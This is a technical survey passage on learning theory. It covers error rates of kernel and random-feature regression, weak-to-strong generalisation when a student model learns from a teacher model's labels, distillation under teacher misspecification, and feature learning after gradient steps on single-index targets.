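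A student can match its teacher even when the target lies outside the function space of the student's kernel. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (2020) finds that, with fixed assumed noise, the error bound is best when the kernel's smoothness exceeds the target's by $d/2$. For a target with one derivative in two dimensions, the best kernel by this bound has a function space that requires two derivatives. The target is therefore outside that space, and the model is misspecified in the usual sense of kernel theory.

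### Source and capacity conditions

Sollich's slow rates come partly from keeping $\sigma_s^2$ fixed, which forces $\lambda$ to shrink as $1/n$. In the modern theory, $\lambda$ can shrink at whatever rate gives the lowest error, and two exponents summarise the problem.

The capacity exponent $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how fast the kernel's weights decay, with $\mu_i$ of order $i^{-1/c}$. A small $c$ means fast decay and a small function space. The source exponent $s$ measures how well the target agrees with those weights. For $f=\sum_ib_ie_i$, it requires

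$$\sum_i\frac{b_i^2}{\mu_i^{2s}}<\infty .$$

At $s=\tfrac12$ this sum is the squared norm of the target, so the target belongs to the kernel's function space. A larger $s$ means the target has even less variance along directions with small weights. If the condition holds only for some $s<\tfrac12$, the target is outside the space.

The learning rate follows from balancing two errors. Ridge regression with enough data recovers a share $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\lambda)$ of direction $i$, so it learns mainly the directions with $\mu_i>\lambda$. There are about $\lambda^{-c}$ of these, each with an estimation error of about $\sigma^2/n$, for a total of order

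$$\frac{\lambda^{-c}}n .$$

The fit loses most of the target along the other directions. Their combined variance is at most $\lambda^{2s}\sum_i b_i^2/\mu_i^{2s}$, because $\mu_i\le\lambda$ for each of them. Shrinkage of the learned directions costs no more than the same order if $s\le1$. The total error is therefore of order $\lambda^{2s}+\lambda^{-c}/n$. The two terms are equal at $\lambda=n^{-1/(2s+c)}$, which gives

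$$\text{test error}\sim n^{-2s/(2s+c)} .$$

No method can achieve a better rate for every target that satisfies the source condition. At best, the rate approaches $1/n$, when the target is smooth and the function space is small. With $s=\tfrac12$ and $c=1$, the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$. With $s=0.1$ and $c=1$, it falls as $n^{-1/6}$, so ten times as much data removes only about a third of the error. Still, the error tends to zero for every $s>0$.

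In Sollich's one-dimensional example, $c=1/m$ and $s$ can be anything below $(m_*-1)/(2m)$. Putting these into the rate gives $n^{-(m_*-1)/m_*}$, which does not depend on the student's $m$. With a well-chosen penalty, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck student therefore learns the $m_*=4$ teacher as fast as the matched student does, up to constants. A bound in *Convergence of Gaussian process regression* shows that, with well-spaced inputs, a Matérn kernel can reach the matched rate even if it is smoother than the target.

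Tuning has practical limits, however. With a length scale of 0.1, the Gaussian kernel's weight on a wave of frequency 20 is about $10^{34}$ times smaller than its weight on the constant. Recovering that wave would require a penalty far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

The theory usually takes $s$ and $c$ as given, but Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026), in *Learning between the peaks*, derive them from the covariance of the inputs. They study Gaussian inputs whose $j$-th coordinate has variance proportional to $j^{-v}$. If $v>1$, a few coordinates carry most of the variance, and the kernel's weights decay at the same rate, so $c=1/v$. The bias then follows the source and capacity rates if the target's coefficients fall fast enough, and otherwise drops abruptly. If $v<1$, the problem stays high-dimensional, and a single capacity exponent no longer describes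 the kernel. Their kernels are polynomials of finite degree, and Rizzi and colleagues note that any part of the target above that degree acts as irreducible noise, which no choice of exponents can describe.

### How many random features preserve the rate

A random feature model has only $p$ features, so it also has its own irreducible bias, which has to stay below the kernel's error. Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that about $\sqrt n\log n$ features can be enough. With $s=\tfrac12$, $c=1$ and $\lambda=n^{-1/2}$, that many features give an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, the same as the exact kernel. Earlier results, including one by Rahimi and Recht, required on the order of $n$ features. This reduction cuts the computing time from order $n^3$ to about $n^2$.

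For targets inside the function space, with $s$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, they preserve the rate with

$$p\sim n^{\frac{1+c(2s-1)}{2s+c}}$$

features, up to a logarithm. When $c$ is close to 0, this means about $\sqrt n$ features at $s=1$ but about $n$ at $s=\tfrac12$. Rudi and Rosasco also show that features adapted to the distribution of the inputs can reduce the number greatly. In simulations on the unit interval with 1,000 to 10,000 samples, they counted how many adapted features were needed to come within 5% of the exact kernel's error. The counts agreed with the theory to within one standard deviation.

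The sampling method matters because ordinary sampling can miss features. Suppose the kernel's weight on frequency $k$ is $(1+k^2)^{-2}$ and each random feature is a single wave, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that 1,000 draws include the cosine of frequency 10 is only about 6%. If they do not, the model cannot express that wave, and the feature is missing until further draws include it. An adapted feature for the same kernel is a peak centred at a random point of the interval. Each peak contains waves of every frequency, so a modest number of peaks can express all the low frequencies.

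### Targets outside the function space

The theory of random features covered targets outside the function space only when $2s+c\ge1$ until October 2026, when Wang replaced this condition with $2s+c>\alpha_0$. The embedding index $\alpha_0$, which lies between $c$ and 1, is the smallest number such that $\sum_i\mu_i^{\alpha}e_i(x)^2$ stays bounded over all inputs for every $\alpha>\alpha_0$. The index is large when some $e_i$ have tall, narrow spikes, and a sample has to be large enough to include points on those spikes. The proof requires about $\lambda^{-\alpha_0}$ samples, and with $\lambda=n^{-1/(2s+c)}$ that is fewer than $n$ exactly when $2s+c>\alpha_0$.

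Waves have no spikes, so their index takes its lowest value, $c$. The condition then holds for every $s>0$, and random feature regression reaches the rate $n^{-2s/(2s+c)}$ however rough the target is. The rate also holds under heavy-tailed noise with a finite third moment, but only for larger samples.

For $s<\tfrac12$, ordinary sampling needs $n^{1/(2s+c)}$ features, up to a logarithmic factor. With $s=0.1$ and $c=\tfrac14$, that is more than 20 million features for 2,048 samples, which defeats the purpose of avoiding an exact kernel. Fully adapted features need only $n^{c/(2s+c)}$, or about 70 in the same case, ignoring constants.

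Wang tested the rates on the unit interval with a kernel whose weights fall as $k^{-4}$, so $c=\alpha_0=\tfrac14$. The tests used adapted features, sample sizes from 128 to 4,096, and 100 repetitions per setting. The table shows the predicted exponent of $1/n$ and the exponents fitted to the five largest sample sizes, for normally distributed noise and heavy-tailed Pareto noise.

| Source exponent $s$ | Target in the function space? | Predicted | Fitted, normal noise | Fitted, Pareto noise |
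|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | no | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Earlier theory did not cover the first two rows. The agreement is good, but the test somewhat favored the method because Wang used the known value of $s$ to set both $p$ and the rate at which $\lambda$ shrinks. Wang used a validation set only to choose the constant factor in $\lambda$. In practice, $s$ is unknown, and the whole penalty has to be chosen using validation data.

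A second experiment fixed the sample size at 2,048 and varied the number of features. The peaks matched the exact kernel's error on every target with about 32 features. Single waves needed many more when the target was rough, but the difference almost disappeared at $s=0.75$.

### Whether features or samples limit the error

*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) gives a formula for the test error at any $n$, $p$ and $\lambda$. The formula depends on the kernel's weights, the target's coefficients and the noise variance.

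With unlimited features, it reduces to Sollich's expression with $b_i^2$ in place of $\mu_i^*$. With unlimited data, it gives the irreducible bias of $p$ random features. Find the threshold $\nu$ for which

$$\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\nu}=p,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \text{irreducible bias}=\sum_i b_i^2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu_i+\nu}.$$

The features capture a share $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\nu)$ of direction $i$, and these shares add up to $p$. Directions with larger weights have larger shares. For ReLU features on the sphere, the equation gives the same value as Mei and Montanari's formula for $u$, the share of the linear part that the features cannot capture.

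Under the source and capacity conditions, this irreducible bias falls as $p^{-2s/c}$ for $s\le\tfrac12$, while the kernel's error falls as $n^{-2s/(2s+c)}$. The two have the same order when $p=n^{c/(2s+c)}$, which is also the smallest number of features that achieves the best rate. With $s=0.1$ and $c=\tfrac14$, a model with 100 features reaches this point at about 4,000 samples, ignoring constants. With more samples, its error levels off at a floor that only more features can lower. With 4,000 samples and 10,000 features, adding features would barely reduce the error.

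For $s\ge\tfrac12$, the smallest number of features is $n^{(2s+c-1)/(2s+c)}$. Defilippis and colleagues present this as an improvement on Rudi and Rosasco's count. At $s=\tfrac12$, $c=\tfrac14$ and 10,000 samples, the two formulas give about 6 and 1,600 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. Much of this gap comes from the assumptions. The new formula requires each random feature to spread over many directions, which rules out single-wave features. For fully adapted features, Rudi and Rosasco's theorem gives the same exponent as the new formula.

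Defilippis and colleagues prove that, in typical settings, the formula's relative error is of order $n^{-1/2}+p^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. Many nonlinear feature maps do not satisfy the assumption about spreading, but the formula agreed closely with simulations in which the researchers had not verified that assumption, including ridge regression on 300 images from Fashion-MNIST.

### Slow decay compared with a true floor

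In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) trained kernels without a ridge penalty on real images, separating odd from even digits on MNIST and two groups of five classes on CIFAR-10. The squared error fell as about $n^{-0.4}$ on MNIST and $n^{-0.1}$ on CIFAR-10, with nearly the same exponents for Gaussian and Laplace kernels. At these rates, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data on MNIST and about 1,000 times as much on CIFAR-10.

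Spigler and colleagues trace the remaining error to the target's components along directions ranked below the first $n$ by kernel weight. Estimating these components from the images gave exponents of 0.36 and 0.07, close to the measured ones. The error can also fall slowly when the student's kernel is exactly right. They prove that, with noise-free labels and inputs on a regular grid, a Laplace student learning from a Laplace teacher in $d$ dimensions has an error of order $n^{-1/d}$. In ten dimensions, halving the error therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data.

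Such a curve is hard to tell from one with a floor, as the following comparison shows. One model has no irreducible bias, and its error falls at the CIFAR-10 rate, as $0.5\,(n/1{,}000)^{-0.1}$. The other has an irreducible bias of 0.35, and the rest of its error falls at the basic rate, as $0.15\,(n/1{,}000)^{-1/2}$.

| Samples | Slow decay, no floor | Irreducible bias of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
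| 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, the two errors differ by at most about 3%, which random variation between datasets could easily hide. The model without a floor has the higher error at 3,000 samples. A clear difference appears only at around 100,000 samples, and even with a million, the model without a floor has only halved its initial error.

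Spigler and colleagues fitted their exponents to the last tenfold increase in sample size, so their curves cannot rule out an error floor on CIFAR-10. But Gaussian and Laplace kernels can approximate any continuous function of the pixels, so any floor would have to come from ambiguous labels rather than irreducible bias.

For random features, raising $p$ is more informative than adding a little more data. If the error does not drop, the cause may be noise, features of the wrong type, slow convergence, or a poorly tuned penalty.

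## What happens when the training labels come from another model with its own features?

So far the labels have come from the target itself, but they can also come from another trained model, which is often cheaper than collecting true labels. This setup has three functions: the target $f$, a teacher $f_T$ fitted to $f$, and a student $f_S$ fitted only to the teacher's outputs. The goal is still for the student to have low error against $f$.

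Interest in this setting grew after a 2023 experiment in which Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4-level language model on the predictions of a GPT-2-level one. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026). When a student outperforms its teacher, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation, and they can calculate when it happens in random feature models.

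### Which errors the student copies

Give the student a fixed feature map, unlimited teacher-labelled inputs and no penalty. Write $Pg$ for the best approximation of a function $g$ by a weighted sum of the student's features. The student then converges to $Pf_T$. Since $f-Pf$ is uncorrelated with every such sum, its error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f-Pf_T\big)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(f-Pf\big)^2}_{\text{student's irreducible bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big(P(f-f_T)\big)^2}_{\text{copied teacher error}} .$$

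The student copies the part of the teacher's error that its own features can express and filters out the rest. It has lower error than the teacher if the part it filters out is larger than its own irreducible bias. A student that can express every function reproduces the teacher, errors included. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also ties the student's improvement over the teacher to the part of the teacher's mistakes that the student can represent.

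Suppose the target is $x$, with $x$ standard normal, and the teacher's only feature is $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$. The teacher's best weight is $2/3$, which gives a mean squared error of $1/3$. A student that fits a straight line to the teacher's outputs cannot fit the quadratic term, so it learns $\tfrac23x$ and has an error of $1/9$.

With the roles swapped, the target is $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ and the teacher fits a straight line. The teacher outputs $x$, with an error of 0.5. A student with the features $x$ and $x^2$ also learns $x$, because the teacher's labels are linear in $x$, so it has the same error despite its extra feature.

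A student whose only feature is $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ does better. It learns a weight of $2/3$ and has an error of $1/6$, even though the labels contain no curvature. Its feature combines slope and curvature in a fixed ratio, so fitting the slope also gives it part of the curvature. A student can recover something its teacher lacks, but only if its features link the missing part to a part that the teacher learned.

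### Stopping the student early

Random features give a teacher errors like those in the first example, because each feature mixes the target with many unrelated functions. Let the target have variance 1 and let $E$ be the error of a teacher fitted by least squares to unlimited data, so that $E$ is its irreducible bias. The leftover $f-f_T$ is uncorrelated with $f_T$, which implies

$$f_T=(1-E)\,f+h ,$$

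where $h$ is uncorrelated with $f$ and has variance $E(1-E)$. The teacher's error is $E^2$ from shrinking the target plus $E(1-E)$ from $h$. A student that removed all of $h$ and kept the rest would have an error of $E^2$.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that a student can benefit in this way simply because it has more features than its teacher. Their student is wide enough to reproduce $h$ completely, but gradient descent learns the functions with large kernel weights first, and they stop it before it learns most of $h$. They also proved that the student's error cannot fall below the order of $E^2$.

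*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* gives a formula for the student's error at any stopping time $t$. For a target of a single polynomial degree on the sphere, it reduces to

$$\big(E+(1-E)e^{-\mu t}\big)^2+E(1-E)\,R(t),$$

where $\mu$ is the kernel's weight on the target's degree and $R(t)$ is the share of $h$ that the student has copied by time $t$. This share rises from 0 to 1, and the functions that contribute most to $h$ are those at the edge of what the teacher can learn.

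The table applies the formula to a quadratic target in 100 dimensions and a teacher with 50,000 ReLU features. The teacher's error is about 1.6% of the target's variance. Time is in units of $1/\mu$, and the kernel weights are high-dimensional approximations.

| Training time | Error from unlearned or shrunken target | Error copied from $h$ | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.001% | 14% |
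| 8 | 0.025% | 0.003% | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.024% | 0.010% | 0.034% |
| 10,000 | 0.024% | 0.34% | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 0.024% | 0.90% | 0.93% |
| unlimited | 0.024% | 1.54% | 1.6% |

Stopping training at any time between 8 and 1,000 leaves the student with an error at least 45 times lower than the teacher's. After time 1,000, the student starts to learn the degree-4 functions, which are in the teacher's outputs but not in the target.

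In general, a teacher with $d^\alpha$ features has an error of order $d^{-(\alpha-k)}$ on a target of degree $k<\alpha$, and a student stopped at the right time has an error of order the square of that, $d^{-2(\alpha-k)}$. The formula implies that the student's error is at least $E^2$ for any activation, target or stopping time. The ReLU results assume that a Gaussian approximation of the features is accurate. The paper supports this assumption with simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions but does not prove it.

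The student's gain over the teacher can be smaller when the target has parts of several degrees. Suppose the target is a quadratic plus a small degree-4 part with variance of order $1/d$, and the teacher has $d^3$ features. The teacher learns the quadratic part but almost nothing of the degree-4 part, so both models have error of order $1/d$. No stopping time reduces the student's error below the teacher's by more than a constant factor.

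When the teacher has $d^5$ features and the target's degree-4 part is of order $d^{-5}$, the teacher can learn both parts, and its error is of order $d^{-3}$. The best student's error is of order $d^{-5}$, which is larger than the square of the teacher's error, $d^{-6}$. By the time the student has learned the small degree-4 part, it has also copied some of the teacher's spurious degree-4 terms.

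### Giving the student a stronger penalty

A ridge penalty, like early stopping, can filter the teacher's errors. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove that in ridge regression, a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty is too weak and reach a lower test error than the teacher.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* calculates how large this benefit can be when both models are random feature models with finite samples, features and penalties. It extends the error formula of Defilippis and colleagues to two training stages and applies it under the source and capacity conditions. Roughly, each fit learns the directions with the largest kernel weights, and the most restrictive of the penalty, the number of samples and the number of features limits how many it learns.

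Suppose the source exponent is $s=\tfrac12$ and the kernel weights fall as $i^{-2}$ (so $c=\tfrac12$), with noise of variance 1, 10,000 true labels and plentiful features. Ignoring constants, the best fit learns $n^{1/3}$, or about 22, directions and has an error of about 0.002. A teacher with too small a penalty might learn 4,000 directions. Label noise adds an error of $1/n$ for each direction, or 0.4 in total.

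A student trained on 10,000 of this teacher's labels, with a penalty that restricts it to the first 22 directions, again has an error of about 0.002. The other 3,978 directions contain most of the teacher's noise and very little of the target. So a student can reach the best possible rate even if its teacher's error doesn't fall as the number of true labels grows. Simulations in a Gaussian model with 20,000 dimensions, averaged over 25 runs, agreed with this prediction.

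In this theory, the student can improve on the teacher's rate only if it learns fewer directions than the teacher did. A well-tuned teacher already learns the right number, so no student can improve on its rate, although a student might still improve by a constant factor. The size of any improvement in rate therefore depends on how poorly the teacher was tuned.

A larger student is also not always better. If label noise dominates the teacher's error and the student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, the student's penalty no longer matters, and the student must have fewer features than the teacher to filter out the noise. If bias dominates, a student can improve the rate even when the true labels have no noise, but only if it has more features than the teacher and the target lies in the kernel's function space.

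The proof bounds the absolute, not relative, gap between the formula and the student's actual error, so the bound is not very informative when the error is tiny. The formula still closely matched simulations with a nonlinear feature map on Gaussian data and on MNIST.

### Giving the student few samples or features

Zeinalpour and Najafi show that neither a penalty nor early stopping is necessary. In their simplest case, the teacher and student fit ridgeless regressions on the same $p$ features, and the student trains on $n_S$ inputs labelled by the teacher. The student copies the teacher exactly if $n_S\ge p$; otherwise it keeps the teacher's weights only along $n_S$ random directions.

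This does not help if all the features are independent with equal variance. The student's average error is then

$$\frac{n_S}{p}\,E_T+\Big(1-\frac{n_S}{p}\Big)S ,$$

where $E_T$ is the teacher's error and $S$ the error of predicting zero. The student beats only teachers that are worse than predicting zero. If the variances differ, the student keeps more of the high-variance directions, where the teacher's weights are more reliable.

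Zeinalpour and Najafi tested this with 400 features, the $i$-th having variance $i^{-\alpha}$. They fitted the teacher to 200 labels with noise of variance 0.5 and averaged over 1,000 runs. The student did better than the teacher once it had more than about 17 teacher-labelled inputs for $\alpha=1.8$, or about 38 for $\alpha=2.2$. With noise of variance 2 and $\alpha=2.2$, it did better with one or two inputs, worse with 3 to 29, and better again above that. The gain shrinks to zero as the number of teacher-labelled inputs, $n_S$, approaches 400.

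Their second case gives each model its own random linear features, $p_T$ for the teacher and $p_S$ for the student. The target depends on $k$ of the $d$ input coordinates, which have variance 1. The others have a small variance $v$, and there is no label noise. A teacher with $p_T>k$ features and unlimited data has an error of about

$$E_T=v\,\frac{d-p_T}{p_T-k}$$

for large $d$. This error consists almost entirely of spurious weight on the low-variance coordinates, of which the student can express a share $(p_S-k)/(d-k)$. With unlimited teacher-labelled inputs, the split at the start of this section gives a student error of

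$$v\,\frac{d-p_S}{p_S-k}+\frac{p_S-k}{d-k}\,E_T .$$

This is below $E_T$ under the same condition as in their theorem. With $d=400$, $k=20$, a total variance of 2 in the other 380 coordinates and 40 teacher features, $E_T$ is about 0.095. The student's error depends on the student's size as follows.

| Student features | Student's irreducible bias | Copied teacher error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
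| 30 | 0.195 | 0.002 | 0.197 |
| 60 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| 110 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.039 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 320 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| 400 or more | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The best student has about 110 features and less than half the teacher's error. A student with fewer features cannot express the target well, and one with more reproduces more of the teacher's mistakes.

When teacher-labelled data are limited, whether the student beats the teacher depends on how many inputs it has. By Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas, the student with 320 features beats the teacher if it has between about 50 and 130 inputs, or more than about 690. Between those ranges it does worse than the teacher, and its error peaks at its interpolation threshold of 320 inputs. They call the smaller of $n_S$ and $p_S$ the active bottleneck because it determines how much of the teacher's error passes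 to the student. Increasing the other only reduces estimation noise.

Their simulations of this second case followed the predicted curves except near $n_S=p_S$. However, the teacher in the main simulation had only 16 features for a target with 20 coordinates, so for large $d$ it misses about 20% of the target's variance. The student has the same omission and can remove only the spurious part of the teacher's error, which shrinks as $1/d$. The student can therefore outperform the teacher, as predicted, by a negligible amount.

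Zeinalpour and Najafi see a parallel in a 2025 study in which Busbridge and colleagues trained language models on other models' outputs. There, too many teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

### When the teacher lacks a feature

Filtering the teacher's labels cannot restore parts of the target that are missing from them. For example, with unlimited data, a ReLU teacher without offsets predicts zero for a purely cubic target because its features cannot express it. An ELU student trained on those predictions learns nothing about the target, although its own features could express it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes the same limit for linear regression, where the part of the target that the teacher cannot express caps the student's performance.

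Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, measured how well a student can appear to be doing in this situation. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and practitioners usually monitor it through the imitation error, $\mathbb{E}(f_T-f_S)^2$. The difference between the true error and the imitation error is

$$\mathbb{E}(f-f_S)^2-\mathbb{E}(f_T-f_S)^2=\mathbb{E}(f-f_T)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f_T)(f_T-f_S)\big].$$

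If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, the last term is zero, and the gap equals the teacher's error.

In their model, the target, teacher and student are all networks with one hidden layer. The target's hidden units share a random factor, computed from the input, that the teacher lacks. Because this factor never appears in the labels, making it stronger doesn't change the student's training or imitation error, but it always raises the true error. This is true almost by construction. Less obviously, the gap between the two errors grows in proportion to the number of hidden units in the target, since every unit contains the same missing factor and the errors add up.

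With 12 hidden units and a missing factor that supplied only 13% of the variance of each unit's input, the gap was about a third of the target's variance and barely depended on the student's size. Hara and Hino conclude that when the student imitates the teacher well but the gap is large, one should improve the teacher rather than enlarge the student. However, measuring the gap requires some true labels.

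Hara and Hino assume in their equations that the student never learns the parts of the teacher's hidden units that are unrelated to the target. They note that without this simplification, a small gap can appear even when the teacher has every shared factor.

The imitation error can also overstate the true error. In the example where the student learns $\tfrac23x$ from a teacher with spurious curvature, its imitation error is $2/9$ and its true error is $1/9$. Training the student longer or adding features to reduce the imitation error would increase its true error.

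### What these models leave out

The lower limit of $E^2$ applies to squared error. It arises because the teacher shrinks the target, which doesn't matter if only the sign of the prediction counts. In the same example, the teacher gives the wrong sign for about 17% of inputs, while the student never does, since $\tfrac23x$ always has the sign of $x$. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies classification with a teacher whose labels are little better than random guesses. In its model, the student goes from random guessing to perfect generalisation as the conditions change.

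The language models in the 2023 experiment also differ from random feature models because they learned their features through extensive pre-training. Features learned this way may link what the teacher captures to what it misses, as the single feature $x+\tfrac12(x^2-1)$ did. Moniri and Hassani prove that this can happen in a nonlinear model, where the student learns easy features from the teacher and uses its own broader pre-training for hard features that the teacher cannot capture. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a student network that learns its features while training on the teacher's labels.

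## Can the bias be removed by learning the features?

Training a network's first layer changes which functions the network can express, so it can remove bias that no amount of data removes from a frozen one. This works only if gradient descent finds the input directions that the target depends on. Most of the theory concerns the simplest case, a target that depends on one direction:

$$f(x)=g(\theta_*^\top x).$$

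Here $\theta_*$ is an unknown vector of length 1 and $g$ is an unknown function of one variable. This target is called a single-index model. If we knew $\theta_*$, we could compute $\theta_*^\top x$ for every input and fit $g$ as an ordinary curve.

### Adding more random features

Worschech and Rosenow (2023), in *Online Learning for the Random Feature Model in the Student-Teacher Framework*, studied widening a random first layer instead of training it. Their student learns from a stream of fresh examples, and their teacher has a single hidden unit with the same activation as the student. After long training, the student's error settles at its irreducible bias. When $p/d$ is large but fixed as $d$ grows, half the mean squared error tends to 0.0075 for the S-shaped activation $\mathrm{erf}(u/\sqrt2)$ and to 0.045 for ReLU. The full mean squared error is then about 4.5% of the target's variance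 for erf and 27% for ReLU, equal to the share of each activation's variance that comes from its nonlinear part.

The bias disappears if one of the random features happens to point in the teacher's direction. In a simulation with 5 input dimensions and 7 features, Worschech and Rosenow turned one feature toward the teacher, and the error fell toward zero as the two aligned. Such alignment is unlikely to occur by chance in high dimensions. They estimate that a model with 100 input dimensions needs about $10^{37}$ random features for a 50% chance that one has an overlap of 0.9 with the teacher.

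That count overstates the difficulty, because a weighted sum of unaligned features can also approximate $g$. But random features are not concentrated in any direction, so learning the degree-$k$ part this way still takes on the order of $d^k$ samples and features, as the steps in $d$ showed.

### One large gradient step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed what a single gradient step on the first layer changes. Their network predicts $\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$, with random initial weights and Gaussian inputs. They take one step on the $w_j$, freeze them, and fit the second layer by ridge regression on fresh data. The step moves each $w_j$ by an amount proportional to

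$$a_j\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i)\big)\,\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)\,x_i .$$

At the start the network's output is close to zero, so the residual $y_i-\hat f(x_i)$ is nearly $y_i$. The slope $\sigma'(w_j^\top x_i)$ equals its average $\mu_1$ plus a remainder that largely averages out. What is left is $\mu_1a_jv$, where

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i .$$

Every hidden unit therefore moves along the same vector $v$, by an amount that depends on its $a_j$. The average of $yx$ is $c_1\theta_*$, where $c_1=\mathbb{E}\,G\,g(G)$ measures the linear part of $g$. So $v$ points toward $\theta_*$, apart from sampling error.

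The step size determines how the network can use this direction. After the step, a feature has the form $\sigma(w_j^\top x+s_j\,\hat g)$, where $\hat g$ is the input's projection on $v$, scaled to variance 1, and $s_j$ is proportional to $a_j$ and the step size. If $s_j$ is tiny, the feature is nearly linear in $\hat g$. Ba and colleagues prove that after such a small step, the error is lower than with the initial random features at any ratio of samples to dimensions, but never lower than that of the best linear model. The gain also vanishes as $p/d$ grows, so widening the network and taking a small step have the same error floor.

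With a step about $\sqrt p$ times larger, $s_j$ is of order 1. Averaging many features with similar $s_j$ cancels their random parts and leaves a function of $\hat g$. For the activation $\mathrm{erf}(u)$, this function is $\mathrm{erf}(s\hat g/\sqrt3)$, so units with $s=\sqrt3$ average to $\mathrm{erf}(\hat g)$. If the target is $\mathrm{erf}(\theta_*^\top x)$, the network can now express it, up to the error in $v$. Ba and colleagues prove that the test error is then of order $d/n$, while the test error of random features stays above the variance of the target's nonlinear part, about 9% of the target's total variance.

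Whether learning the features removes the bias depends partly on how well the activation matches the target. For a tanh network and a tanh target, the error has been proved only to fall below the random-feature floor, and for other pairs one gradient step may not be enough.

*Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) uses the replica method to derive a formula for the error itself. After the step, the network can fit nonlinear functions of $\hat g$ but only linear functions of the remaining directions. In a simulation with 2,000 input dimensions, 2,000 hidden units and a tanh target, the frozen network learned a straight line along $\theta_*$. After a gradient step on 5,000 samples, the network learned a close copy of the tanh curve.

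### How many samples the step needs

The sampling error in $v$ has a squared length of about $\frac dn\,\mathbb{E}y^2$, spread over all $d$ directions. The squared overlap between $v$ and $\theta_*$, when both have length 1, is therefore

$$r=\frac{c_1^2}{c_1^2+\frac dn\,\mathbb{E}y^2},$$

which agrees with the formula of Cui and colleagues. A model that can fit any function of $\hat g$ captures a share $r^k$ of the target's degree-$k$ part, because the degree-$k$ Hermite polynomials of two projections have a squared correlation of $r^k$.

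The table applies this to noiseless samples of the earlier target $x_1+\tfrac12(x_1^2-1)$, which has variance 1.5. The last column gives the lowest error that the dimension count allows for a kernel that treats all directions alike, trained on the same samples in 1,000 dimensions.

| Samples per dimension, $n/d$ | Squared overlap $r$ | Irreducible bias with the learned direction | Lowest possible kernel error |
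|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

With few samples, the learned direction is too inaccurate to help. From about four samples per dimension, it gives the lower floor. The network also keeps its random features, which can fit a linear function of the other directions, so it can do somewhat better than the third column shows.

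The step works with $n$ of order $d$ only if $c_1\neq0$. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that one step needs on the order of $d^k$ samples, where the leap index $k$ is the lowest degree in the target.

The case $k=2$ shows why. If $g$ has no linear part, the useful signal in the step is proportional to the unit's initial overlap with $\theta_*$, which is about $1/\sqrt d$. The sampling error is still about $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the two are about equal when $n=d^2$.

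The number of samples needed thus depends on the target's highest degree for random features and on its lowest degree for one gradient step. If $g$ has parts of degree 1 and 4, random features need about $d^4$ samples and one gradient step needs about $d$. If $g$ is purely cubic, both need about $d^3$.

Many small steps can do better. Dandi and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent on one fresh sample at a time needs about $d^{k-1}$ samples for $k>2$, and that a smoothed version needs about $d^{k/2}$. For polynomial $g$, *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) notes that efficient methods reach the statistical limit up to logarithmic factors.

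### Directions that training does not find

When a target depends on several directions, one large gradient step on a batch of size $n$ of order $d$ finds only the direction of its linear part. Further steps, each on a fresh batch of that size, can find more. Dandi and colleagues show that the next step learns a direction if the target is linear in it once the directions already learned are held fixed.

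For the target $z_1+z_1z_2$, where the $z_i$ are coordinates of the input, the first step finds $z_1$. With $z_1$ fixed, the target is linear in $z_2$ with slope $z_1$, so the second step finds $z_2$. For the target $z_1+z_2z_3$, fixing $z_1$ leaves $z_2z_3$, which has no linear part, and no fixed number of such steps finds $z_2$ or $z_3$.

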